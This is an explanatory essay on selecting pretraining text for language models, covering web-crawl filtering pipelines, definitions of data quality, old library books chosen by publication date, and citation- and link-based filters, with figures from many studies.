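# Filtering AI training data with trusted human-written texts, and the limits of machine judges of quality

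## What a training-data filter has to decide

Training-data filtering is the selection of the text from which a large language model learns. The model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. During this stage, it repeatedly processes part of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. It does this for spam and encyclopedia articles alike, without checking whether the text is correct or worth imitating, so any judgement about the text has to happen before the model trains on it.

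### Where the text comes from

Pretraining takes trillions of tokens. Marin, an open project for building language models, started its latest large run from 152 public datasets, which contain 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens (Held, 2026, *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*).

Most training text begins as a web crawl, a bulk copy of public web pages. The usual supplier is Common Crawl, a non-profit that has collected pages since 2007 and now holds over 300 billion of them. According to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the newest crawl ran for two weeks and collected 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts. A little over a third of the addresses were new to the archive. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, extracted the text of every crawl from before 2023, which produced 200 billion documents, or 240 trillion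 tokens. They built this pool for testing filters. Researchers apply different filters to the same raw text, train the same model on each result, and compare the models.

Other sources supply much less training data than the web. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data, reports in *Olmo 3* (2025) that 76.1% of its model's pretraining tokens come from web pages, 13.6% from scientific PDFs and 6.9% from computer code. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply 0.04%.

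### From raw crawl to training set

The same project is a good case study because it gives document counts for nearly every step between the crawl and the finished dataset.

| After this step | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Raw crawl | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based cleaning and language detection | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
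| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Selection by quality and topic | 3.15 billion |

Before a filter can judge a web page, a program has to extract the article from code that also contains menus, advertisements and formatting instructions. The choice of program affects how well the trained model performs. For DataComp-LM, Li and colleagues trained the same model on text from three extractors, applying identical cleaning rules afterwards. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the model scored 24.1 and 24.5 with the two stricter extractors, and 20.7 with the ready-made text that Common Crawl supplies.

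Rule-based cleaning applies crude tests that take almost no computation per page. The Olmo 3 rules first drop pages whose addresses are on a block list of spam and adult sites. They then drop pages that are very short or very long, have too many symbols or too few letters, repeat themselves, or contain stock spam phrases. A small language detector then keeps only pages with English text. Together these steps remove 84.6% of the documents.

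Removing duplicates cuts the next largest share of the data. Crawlers visit the same site repeatedly, and sites copy one another, so 67% of what survived the rules was exact copies. A looser comparison caught pages that differ only in a header or footer, and a last pass cut long passages that recur across documents. People copy what they value, so the number of copies is a weak sign of quality. The builders knowingly discarded that sign and later repeated high-scoring documents on purpose.

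The step that pipeline builders usually call quality filtering comes last. A quality classifier, a small model trained on examples of good and ordinary text, scores each remaining document. DataComp-LM kept the top 10%. The Olmo 3 team sorted pages into 24 topics and 20 quality bands and drew more heavily on the upper bands. Marin's team ran just over 1,000 small training experiments to estimate how much to draw from each of 200 such groups. Current filters therefore often determine how many times a document appears in training, as well as whether it appears at all.

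The steps before the classifier also decide which documents to keep. In the Olmo 3 case, they removed about 96% of the raw documents. Many of these were copies, but rules alone removed more than 200 billion documents.

The order of steps is not fixed either. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) replaces both the extractor and the filters with one language model that follows a written description of useful training text. This yields 13.5 times as many tokens as the DataComp-LM recipe from the same crawl data. A large model is too slow to process the whole web, so a chain of small, fast models imitates its decisions, matching 94.6% of them.

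### Five things "quality" can mean

All of these procedures are said to select for quality, but the word is rarely defined. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) point out in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* that the builders of two influential pipelines, including the one for OpenAI's GPT-3, referred to "high-quality" text and gave Wikipedia as an example, but never explained what they meant.

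People use "quality" for at least five different properties of a text. The text may be true, well written (grammatical, coherent and complete), written by a person rather than a machine, or harmless, meaning it contains no private data, abuse or pornography. It may also be useful, meaning that training on it makes a model better at the tasks people want it for.

A news article can be well written but false. Gururangan and colleagues tested how a real filter handles such material. They rebuilt GPT-3's classifier, which separates books, Wikipedia and popular web articles from ordinary crawl text, and ran it on 9,900 articles from outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets they rate as unreliable. The two sets of scores were statistically indistinguishable (p = 0.085). With nearly 18,000 articles, any difference large enough to matter would have shown up. The ratings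 apply to outlets, not single articles, so some of the "unreliable" articles were no doubt accurate. Still, one would expect this result from a classifier that uses only words and word pairs. The classifier also didn't track literary merit very well, since it scored Pulitzer-winning poetry and drama below a collection of self-published novels.

A filter also has to exclude some accurate documents, such as bank statements, because they are private. Personal details alone don't identify these documents, since a conference paper may contain the same name and employer as a bank statement and still be fit for use. When cleaning PDFs, the Olmo 3 team therefore asked whether each one was a type of document meant for the public. This test removed 4.9% of the PDFs remaining at that point.

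Whether a human wrote a text is a separate question from whether the text is correct and clear, because people write forum posts full of mistakes and a machine can explain photosynthesis accurately and clearly.

Some newer pipelines score several properties separately. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) uses models to rate factual accuracy, coherence, grammar and safety, among other things. These models presumably see only the document, so their ratings of factual accuracy are closer to ratings of plausibility. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give every page nine scores, which they describe as largely independent. Some pairs are, such as coherence and practical helpfulness, which have a correlation of only 0.08. But coherence and logicality have a correlation of 0.61, so the nine scores partly overlap. A single quality score would still hide the differences between them.

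Unlike the other criteria, usefulness can't be judged by reading. Xie's *What is data quality?* defines quality as how well a model scores on the relevant tasks after training on data from a given source, with the model, computing budget and training method held fixed. On this definition, quality belongs to the source or process that generates the data, not to a single document. Xie gives the example of a web that contains a million copies of the best document in existence. A filter that picks the million highest-scoring documents would pick only those copies and produce a terrible training set.

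The same text can be useful to one model and useless to another. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared models trained on an unfiltered crawl with models trained on several filtered versions of it. With enough training, a model with a billion parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) did best on the unfiltered crawl, but smaller models and shorter runs did better on filtered text. Held says of Marin's data that fairly poor documents are still useful, since much of the text a model is given in use will be messy. In the DataComp-LM experiments, human judgements of quality were of limited value for finding the text that makes models better. People who read a document carefully can say a good deal about whether it is true, well written or harmless, but they seem to be rather bad at predicting whether it will improve a model.

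### The trusted set and its uses

Every filter needs a reference point, and the most common one is a trusted set, a collection of texts assumed to be good, usually because people wrote, edited or selected them. Library books, Wikipedia and much-cited papers are typical. But Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a study of quality classifiers by researchers at Apple, note that such sets may also contain sentences from a sufficiently good language model.

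One use of a trusted set is to train on it alone, but even a large trusted set is small compared with the data used for pretraining. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Zittrain, 2025) presents 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard Library, which total 242 billion tokens. That is about 4% of what Olmo 3 used for pretraining and 1% of what Marin started from.

A trusted set can also supply the examples that train a classifier to score all other text, and this set can be tiny. Nait Saada and colleagues tried sets ranging from 6.3 million documents of web mathematics down to the 2,250 items of a science quiz, and used each one to select text from a crawl of 32 trillion tokens. Any oddity in a small set therefore affects how a vast amount of text is scored.

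The remaining use of trusted documents is to check a filter. One can run the filter over them and count how many it throws away, or train a model on the filter's output and measure how well the model predicts the trusted text. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models this way and found that stricter filtering usually raised their quiz scores but, past a certain point, often made them worse at predicting the texts used as examples of quality. The same documents should not serve as both examples and test, since a classifier will naturally rate the texts it learned from highly.

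### Two ways to be wrong

A filter makes a false acceptance when it keeps a bad document and a false rejection when it discards a good one. Its retention rate is the share of all documents that it keeps.

Suppose a crawl has 1,000 documents, of which a careful reader would call 200 good and 800 bad. A filter keeps 150 good documents and 100 bad ones, so its retention rate is 25%. Its false rejection rate is also 25%, because it discards 50 of the 200 good documents. Its false acceptance rate is only 12.5%, or 100 of the 800 bad documents, but those 100 make up 40% of the new training set because bad documents were so common in the crawl. The retention rate alone is not enough to work out the error rates or the share of bad documents in the new set. Picking 250 documents at random would also give a retention rate of 25%, but it would keep about 50 good documents and 200 bad ones.

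False rejections are the harder error to notice, because people inspect the training set more often than the discarded pages. The CuraWeb project found many of them. A standard rule against garbled pages discards any page whose ratio of alphabetic characters is below 0.8, which also removes mathematics pages full of formulas. Li and colleagues lowered that limit to 0.26, loosened two other rules, dropped five more, and exempted mathematics, science and code from the rules. This step then kept 87.3% of documents (34.2 billion), up from 32.6% (12.7 billion). In a sample they checked by hand and with a model's help, the new rules wrongly rejected 5 to 10% of the high-quality documents.

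They take the jump in retention as proof that the old rules discarded too much useful text, but the extra 21.5 billion documents might have been junk. Their next step, a model-based filter that left 23.2 billion documents, provides better evidence. At least 10.5 billion of those documents would have failed the old rules, even if every document that passed the old rules also passed this filter. But the filter relied on a small model trained on grades that GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, gave to 500,000 documents, so the evidence that those 10.5 billion documents are useful comes largely from a model's scores.

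People can check very little of this text. At one minute per document, reading the 9.7 billion documents left after Olmo 3's duplicate removal would take about 80,000 working years. A machine can judge the rest, but someone must first train it to recognize good text, using examples or grades that also need to be checked.

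## Books chosen by library catalogue and publication date

Model builders can avoid judging billions of documents themselves by relying on judgements others have already made. Publishers choose which manuscripts to print, librarians choose which books to acquire, and cataloguers record what each book is and when it appeared. A model builder who takes every catalogued book published before a chosen year gets a trusted set without reading any of it. If the year is early enough, almost none of the text can have come from a language model.

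### From catalogue record to training text

The best-documented example is Institutional Books, the Harvard Library collection. Google began scanning the library's books in 2006, and Cargnelutti, Zittrain and colleagues describe how they later turned the scans into a dataset.

The team started from catalogue records for 1,075,899 volumes. Each record has two date fields and a barcode that links it to the scanned pages. A program took the first date, or the second if the first was unusable. It rejected incomplete dates, and it also rejected all periodicals because their records give the lifespan of the whole series. Only 68% of the records had a usable date. Some of the failures look easy to repair. For example, cataloguers write "18uu" for a book from an unknown year in the nineteenth century. A rule that reads unknown digits as nines would treat the book as published in 1899, the latest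 possible year, and could safely admit it.

Harvard used these dates to describe the collection, but chose which volumes to release by copyright status. Publication date and copyright status are closely related because US copyright has expired on works published before 1931. Free library collections therefore contain far fewer books from after about 1930, and dataset builders who want later books usually have to buy or license them.

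Optical character recognition (OCR) software converts the scanned pages into text. Google's own quality score for the Harvard text averages 88 out of 100, and a second program gave almost the same average. The two scores differ by about ten points on books from the eighteenth and twentieth centuries, which the team could not fully explain. Tables, graphs and sheet music came out worst.

Transcription errors make training less effective. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) compared models trained on different transcriptions of the same pre-1931 texts. With the same amount of computing, models trained on conventional OCR text reached only 30% of the performance of those trained on human transcriptions. Simple pattern-based cleaning of the OCR text raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription systems built on vision-language models make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes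 inserted modern facts into the old texts. So a collection chosen to exclude machine writing can pick some up during transcription.

Libraries try not to buy the same book twice, so removing duplicates is a much smaller job for their collections than for the web, where exact copies can outnumber originals. The Harvard team computed a fingerprint of each volume's text and grouped volumes whose fingerprints matched. About 41,000 volumes, or 3.8% of the collection, were surplus near-copies.

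Filters designed for web pages can damage books. Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, point out that an English-only rule would discard half the Harvard collection, and that deleting every repeated passage would leave books in fragments. Their cleaned version removes page numbers, running headers and pages scanned twice. It labels forewords, indexes and repeated paragraphs but keeps them, so that each user can decide what to drop. Cleaning reduced the collection from 242 billion tokens to 217 billion.

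### What a catalogue record is evidence of

George William Hunter's *A Civic Biology* (1914) was a widely used American school textbook. A catalogue record is good evidence that the American Book Company published it in 1914 and that a library chose to keep a copy. A model builder would not learn from the record that the book also ranks the human races, with white people at the top, and recommends eugenics.

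Research libraries collect propaganda, quack medicine and refuted theories because scholars study them, so a library's decision to acquire a book isn't an endorsement of its contents. Some national libraries don't choose their books, because the law requires publishers to send them a copy of everything. Publication is a somewhat better sign of quality, because a publisher risked money on the book and an editor usually read it. Of the five meanings of "quality" in the previous section, a catalogue record is strong evidence of human authorship (for old books), moderate evidence of good writing, weak evidence of truth, and no evidence that the contents are still current.

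Subject headings would help a dataset builder separate chemistry books from sermons, but only 43% of the Harvard records had any. The team had to train a small model to assign topics from titles, authors and dates, so even this simplest kind of selection soon involves a machine classifier.

### Choosing the cut-off year

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so "published before 2022" is a natural cut-off. A more cautious builder might choose 2015, before any modern language model existed.

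The earlier cut-off, 2015, excludes some machine-written text. In 2019 Springer Nature published *Lithium-Ion Batteries*, a research summary compiled by software and credited to "Beta Writer". OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 also appeared between the two cut-offs. But the 2015 cut-off still admits some software-generated books. By 2008 Philip Parker, a management professor, had used software to produce more than 200,000 titles, mostly market reports and other compilations. I suspect that also requiring a library to have acquired each book would exclude most of these titles, except those acquired in the occasional indiscriminate bulk purchase.

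A 2015 cut-off excludes seven more years of knowledge than a 2022 one. Books from before 2015 contain nothing about the detection of gravitational waves, the transformer design behind today's language models, Covid-19 or the mRNA vaccines. A 2022 cut-off keeps the early accounts of all of these, although it is now almost five years out of date. The later year looks better for books from established publishers, who printed very little machine-written text before 2022. The main benefit of 2015 is a safety margin, because a chatbot-era book would pass the filter only if its listed date were wrong by at least eight years.

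Some later text gets past a cut-off because a book's date is wrong. Levine and colleagues also found old books with modern introductions and footnotes. Reprints cause errors in both directions. A 2024 reprint of a 1950 novel is excluded even though all of the novel's text is old. The standard library record lists a reprint's own date first and the original's date second. Harvard takes the first, which is the cautious choice, but when that year is incomplete it falls back on the second, which makes the reprint look as old as the original.

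Levine and colleagues built a classifier to catch documents with anachronistic phrases, but some later text still got through. Their model has a cut-off at the end of 1930, yet it correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and produced details about the United Nations and the division of Germany. These leaks were easy to recognize, but a chatbot's paragraph about geology in a book wrongly dated 2021 might contain no fact that reveals when it was written.

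### The 2026 trade in printed books

Companies are buying printed books on a large scale, although the evidence that they select them by date is thinner than the headlines suggest.

In July 2026, 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* reported that ISBNdb, which runs a large database of book records, was offering to source printed books for AI companies. On its website, the company described print from before the language-model era as "structurally guaranteed" to be free of AI-generated text, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* (2026). Training on AI-generated text can make later models worse through model collapse, the loss of rare content over repeated rounds of training. The Next Web's *AI firms are buying up old books* describes a second selling point, which is that older books predate the tools authors now use to plant text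 meant to sabotage models.

ISBNdb took down its offer, the best-known sales pitch for pre-2022 print books, nine days after the first story. According to 404 Media, the company said that it had never bought, scanned or sold a book, and that the page was "a test of market interest". The offer's word "guaranteed" was too strong, given Parker's catalogue and the Springer book.

Maiberg (2026) describes in *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* how a bookseller hid a tracking device in an anonymous order of about 1,000 books. The shipment went from California through Wisconsin to an Amazon building in Las Vegas, where employees described cutting off spines and scanning the loose pages. Amazon said only that it buys books to develop and improve its products and services.

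*This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, according to court records, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had earlier bought and scanned millions of books in the same way. The company says none of its programs acquires or destroys rare or antiquarian books. A US judge ruled in 2025 that training on purchased books was fair use, partly because each scan replaced a destroyed original. Sharing scans would weaken that argument, so every company has a reason to buy and cut up its own copies.

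The best sign of selection by date is a spreadsheet that Sataua obtained from a Dutch bookseller. A buyer calling itself 2077AI had asked for 3,001 titles, mostly academic books from 2020 and 2021. This fits a buyer who wanted the newest books from before a 2022 cut-off. But the buyer didn't mention AI in the request, and 2077AI didn't answer questions about it.

From one warehouse worker's account, Amazon seems to have been filling gaps in a collection rather than choosing books by age. In *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training* (Maiberg, 2026), the worker recalls library discards and government papers, but also many brand-new books, some still sealed. The worker had heard that staff at the next station scanned barcodes to see which books the company needed and to weed out duplicates.

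Booksellers' reports fit either explanation. According to Bilanz's *Alte Bücher werden in kleine Stücke zerlegt und für KI-Training genutzt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal story, buyers with names like "Red Sparrow Project" ordered many unrelated titles at once, sometimes hundreds, and never haggled. Orders were still surging in December, and many sellers could only guess who the buyers were, according to Inquisitr's *Used booksellers see mass orders for obscure titles as AI training suspected* (2026). Much of the text in obscure academic books has never been on the web, which is a simpler reason to want them than their publication date.

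### How far a million books go

A book of 100,000 words is about 133,000 tokens, so a million such books contain about 0.13 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, over 100 times as many. The DataComp-LM crawl pool has 240 trillion, about 1,800 times as many as the books, although filters would discard most of that.

Harvard's volumes contain about 246,000 tokens each, more than this estimate. They average 367 pages, and both scanning errors and languages other than English tend to increase the number of tokens per word. Even at that length, matching the size of Llama 3's training data would take about 61 million volumes. At 133,000 tokens each, it would take 113 million, which is close to Google's 2010 estimate of 130 million different books in the world.

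Other open collections are larger because they include more than books. *Common Corpus* (Langlais and colleagues, 2025) has about 2 trillion tokens, a little under half of them from old books, newspapers and similar cultural collections. Its creators also wrote the second OCR-scoring program that Harvard used. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) contains 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including books, research papers and code. Its creators trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, which performed about as well as models of the same size from Meta's first two Llama generations, with a similar computing budget. This is encouraging for openly licensed text in general, but it provides little evidence about books, which were only part of the data.

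A builder who runs out of books can train on the same ones again. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, tested this with models of up to 9 billion parameters. Up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as fresh text, and further passes added less and less. They summarized the results in a formula:

D′ = U + 15.4 × U × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. Four passes (R = 3) are as useful as about 3.7 times the original amount of text, all of it fresh. Sixteen passes are equivalent to about 10.6 times, and no number of passes is equivalent to more than 16.4 times. By this formula, a million average books could replace at most about 2.2 trillion fresh tokens, or a seventh of Llama 3's training data,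 however often they were repeated. The exact limit is an extrapolation from web text and fairly small models, but the formula's constant would have to be several times larger for the books to match Llama 3's data.

### Models trained only on old text

Several groups have trained models solely on text from before a fixed year, mainly for historical research. A modern model that "predicts" the First World War may be repeating later accounts of it, which shouldn't be possible for a model with a 1913 cut-off. These models are also the purest test of training only on a trusted set.

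In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, almost 98% of it from Harvard's books. They went over the text 2.59 times, which by the formula above did very little harm. They removed library stamps, donor notes and web addresses because an earlier model trained on nineteenth-century London texts had learned to produce "Digitized by Google". *Introducing talkie* describes a larger model, talkie, trained on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law from before 1931.

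Luo and colleagues gave these and other models two multiple-choice tests. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday description. A model that guessed at random would score about 25% on either test.

| Model | Newest text | Parameters (billions) | ARC-Easy (%) | HellaSwag (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM-v2 | 1875 | 1.2 | 30.3 | 25.9 |
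| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 36.7 | 32.3 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 43.3 | 36.1 |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 | 50.8 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77.4 | 65.9 |

Luo and colleagues call TypewriterLM's results competitive, which seems generous. GPT-2 XL, a web-trained model from 2019 with less than a quarter of the parameters, beats it on both tests. We can't tell from the table how much of the gap is due to the age of the text, because the models also differ in size and in the amount of training text.

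For a cleaner comparison, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie with the same design and the same amount of computing, but on filtered web pages. The twin did better on average. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models did similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor OCR and the mix of subjects explain the rest of the gap. If so, the comparison mostly measures the quality of the scans and doesn't show that librarians choose worse text than web filters do.

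They also tested whether models trained on no text about digital computers could write Python code after seeing a few examples. Given 100 attempts per problem, the models solved some problems, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the most impressive case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward by five, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

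The cut-offs mostly work despite the leaks. Luo and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The historical models assigned lower probabilities to events after their cut-offs, while a modern Llama model's probabilities changed little across the period. Finance researchers have built similar models with yearly cut-offs from 2000 to 2024, each trained on roughly 100 billion tokens, so a model with a 2015 cut-off is feasible at a small scale.

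Turning such a model into a chatbot reintroduces modern models. Levine and colleagues took their first training conversations from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Claude models to grade talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it. An earlier version spoke in listicles after this process. Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing an answer to contain only words from a passage written before 1914 and a short list of function words, but they still used modern models to write some of the questions and rank the results.

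### Adding curated sources to web text

Few builders would train a general-purpose model on library books alone, so it is more practical to ask whether adding curated text to web text helps. The DataComp-LM team tested this by mixing a standard bundle of curated sources, including Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and code, into several web datasets and comparing the trained models.

The result depended on how well the web text had already been filtered. Mixing the bundle into C4, an older dataset cleaned only with simple rules, raised the benchmark score by 2.2 points. Mixing it into the team's own dataset, for which a classifier had kept only the top-scoring pages, lowered the score by 1.2 points. With a fixed training budget, every curated token replaces a web token, so the bundle was apparently more useful than the average page in C4 but less useful than the average page the classifier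 kept.

This result counts against the idea that human-vetted text is always better, but the test has limits. It tested the books only as part of a single bundle, so they might have helped while something else in the bundle hurt. The benchmarks also consist mainly of short questions, so they are a poor measure of any benefit from books being longer than web pages. More than 629,000 of Harvard's volumes exceed 100,000 tokens, and the developers of K2-V2, a reasoning model, used the collection as a source of long documents in a later stage of training.

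### Outdated science and old prejudice

About 60% of the Harvard volumes were published between 1820 and 1920. Their medicine predates penicillin and their geology predates plate tectonics. Many of their authors took racial hierarchy for granted, as Hunter did. Cargnelutti and colleagues warn users about racism, sexism and colonial attitudes in the collection, and Levine and colleagues warn that talkie can produce offensive text.

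This problem comes from copyright more than from catalogues. A builder who buys books published up to 2021 gets modern medicine and modern histories of eugenics using the same selection method. But this only helps builders who can afford to buy and scan millions of books. Those who depend on free collections are left with older books.

Another reply is that old books do little harm in a large mixture. Institutional Books would be a small part of a mixture like Marin's, and the rest contains plenty of text that contradicts the old errors. A model trained only on text from before 1914 would see those errors contradicted only by critics of that period. This reply is weaker if a builder repeats the books many times because they are "trusted", or uses them to teach a classifier what good text looks like.

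Developers can put the publication year at the start of each text during training, so that the model can learn to associate a claim about race or medicine with 1914 and not with the present. Deleting the offensive books instead would serve historians poorly, because they need to know what people believed, and it would require someone to judge nearly a million volumes. A third of the records in Harvard's collection have no usable date, so someone would first have to estimate a year for each of them.

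## Papers and pages chosen by citations, links and votes

Researchers cite papers, website owners link to pages, and forum users vote for posts. These citations, links and votes record the choices of many more people than a book's catalogue record, which shows that one publisher and one library thought the book worth having.

### Setting a citation threshold

The simplest rule keeps every paper with at least 100 citations, for example, but it treats fields very unequally. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, report that in 2016 recent papers in Nature averaged 44 citations a year and those in Science 38. The averages were 6 to 10 in two top economics journals and 3 to 6 in three top psychology journals. At those rates, an average Nature paper would reach 100 citations in under three years, while an average paper in the psychology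 journals would need 17 to 33 years. Prestige explains some of this gap, but Nature and Science also publish a lot of biology, a large field whose papers have long reference lists.

A builder can correct for this by comparing each paper only with others from the same field and year. A common measure is the normalized citation score:

s = c / e

Here c is the paper's citation count and e is the average count for papers from its field and year, so an average paper scores 1. A few famous papers can pull e far above what most papers receive, so a percentile is safer, and the builder might keep the top 10% of each field and year. According to *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, nearly 40% of psychology articles receive five or fewer citations within three years of publication, and only 1.3% receive more than 50. A flat rule of "more than 50 citations in three years" would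 discard almost all psychology articles.

Age is harder to correct for. Counting only the citations from a paper's first three years makes old and new papers comparable, but a paper published last year has no three-year count. In December 2026, the newest eligible papers date from December 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out. A five-year window would move that date back to December 2021, which would exclude nearly all chatbot-written papers but also five years of science. Ranking new papers against others of the same age doesn't help much, because most have so few citations after six months that one more can move a paper ahead of a large part of its field.

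The resulting set would be small. Ten million papers of 6,000 words each come to about 80 billion tokens, or half a percent of what Meta used to train Llama 3.

### Whether much-cited findings hold up

A citation threshold is based on the assumption that much-cited papers are more reliable than others. The most direct test is replication, in which an independent team repeats a study with new data. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used 80 papers from three large replication projects: 41 in psychology, 18 in economics, and 21 social science experiments from Nature and Science. The projects drew on all the experimental papers that certain journals published in a set period, so nobody picked these findings for being famous or suspicious. Half of the 80 papers failed to replicate, meaning the new study found no statistically significant effect in the original direction.

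The papers that failed to replicate had an average of 153 more citations each up to the end of 2019, or about 16 more a year. The gap existed before the replications came out and did not close afterwards. Of the roughly 2,000 later citations of the failed findings that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy could check, only 12% acknowledged the failure.

They suggest that journals accept weaker evidence when a finding is more interesting. This remains a guess, since nobody could compare these papers with the ones that journals had rejected. Before the replications, experts had bet on which findings would hold up, and the papers they rated less likely to replicate had more citations. So researchers in these fields could spot many of the doubtful papers, but that did not keep the citation counts down.

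The evidence for the citation gap is weaker than the headline number makes it look. The gap was largest for the Nature and Science papers, but only eight of those failed, and a few famous papers can shift an average that much. Among the psychology papers, the gap was small and not statistically significant.

Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, examined a larger sample of 190 replication attempts, mostly in psychology, of which 80 succeeded. Citation counts were almost no help in predicting which ones would succeed. If anything, the estimate suggested that much-cited papers replicate slightly more often. They also checked 45,144 articles with a program that recalculates the statistics printed in a paper. About one in eight contained an error that changed whether a result counted as significant. Those articles had 52 citations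 on average, against 47 for the rest, but citations no longer predicted errors once the analysis allowed for field, year and the number of tests.

Together, the two studies suggest that a high citation count is almost no help in predicting whether a finding in the social and behavioural sciences will replicate. In the largest recent project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate findings from 164 papers in 54 journals and succeeded for 49.3% of the papers. If citations are unrelated to replication, a filter that kept the most-cited tenth of such papers would do no better than one that kept a random tenth, and about half of the papers it kept would fail to replicate.

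In some other fields, reproducible work is cited more. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* examined computer models of biological processes and found that, among papers from 2013 to 2020, those with reproducible models had about 30% more citations than those without. This makes sense, because researchers can build on a model only if it runs, but they can mention a striking psychology result without relying on it. Heavily cited papers can still be hard to check, though. *Replicability of simulation studies for the investigation of statistical methods* examined a set of influential papers that test statistical methods by simulation. Each had between 1,650 and 7,098 citations, and none came with open data or code.

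Researchers gradually cite a psychology paper less after a failed replication. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, compared the citations of 228 papers after failed replications with the number predicted from their earlier citations. The papers averaged 20.8 citations a year instead of the predicted 24.1, a drop of 14%, and the decline grew over time. Other criticism may have caused part of the decline. A threshold on total citations can't detect this decline, because a paper's total never goes down.

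*Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, a psychology paper from 2002, has more than 2,100 citations and is on many university reading lists. It reported that people did better work when someone else set a separate deadline for each task. *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2026), an August post on the research blog Data Colada, described a new study that failed to replicate one of the 2002 paper's experiments and reported evidence of fraud in the original data. A citation filter would still rank the paper among the most trustworthy in its field, as it would have a month before the post.

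All of this concerns truth, which is only one meaning of "quality". Tyner and colleagues stress that a single failed replication doesn't prove a finding false. Even a paper with a false finding can describe an experiment clearly, and a model could learn a good deal about statistics and scientific prose from it.

### Retractions, bought citations and machine-written papers

A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a paper. Researchers cite papers significantly less often after a retraction, but many who still cite them seem unaware of the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction and found that only 5.4% mentioned the retraction.

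Retracted papers are easier to remove from training data than papers whose findings failed to replicate. Retraction Watch keeps a public database of retracted papers, and developers can use each paper's identifier to find it in a training set. This method will miss copies on other websites, which often lack the retraction notice. It also depends on journals retracting papers promptly. The Lancet took 12 years to retract Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism.

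Authors can also raise their own citation counts. Dougherty and Horne list several factors that affect citations but have little to do with the research, including the length of the title, the size of the author's social network and the use of social media. Advice on exploiting these factors is easy to find. Buying citations is more direct. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, posed as a fictional scientist and bought 50 citations from a vendor.

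Language models make this kind of fraud easier, because a paper written only to cite other papers needs no readers. They can also affect the citations in honest papers. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) estimated from changes in word use that language models had helped with at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. Most of these presumably describe real research, but if a model also suggested some of the references, those citations reflect the model's choices more than a researcher's reading. So a paper written entirely by people in 2015 can owe part of its current citation count to language models. A careful builder could count only citations made before 2022, but that would make the threshold even harder for recent papers to meet.

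### Links between web pages

The web's closest equivalent to a citation is a link. PageRank, the method on which Google built its search engine, scores a page by the links it receives and gives more weight to links from pages that score highly themselves:

PageRank(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PageRank(q)/L(q)

The sum runs over every page q that links to p. L(q) is the number of links on page q, so a page divides its influence among all the pages it links to. N is the total number of pages, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. Since each score depends on other scores, a program starts with equal values and repeats the calculation until the scores barely change.

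Li and colleagues tested PageRank as a quality filter for DataComp-LM. They took web text that had already gone through rule-based cleaning and duplicate removal, kept the 20% of pages with the highest PageRank, and trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on them. The model scored 26.1 on their core set of 22 tasks, compared with 27.5 when trained without this filter, so selecting by links made the data slightly worse. The average over all 53 tasks also fell, from 14.6 to 12.9.

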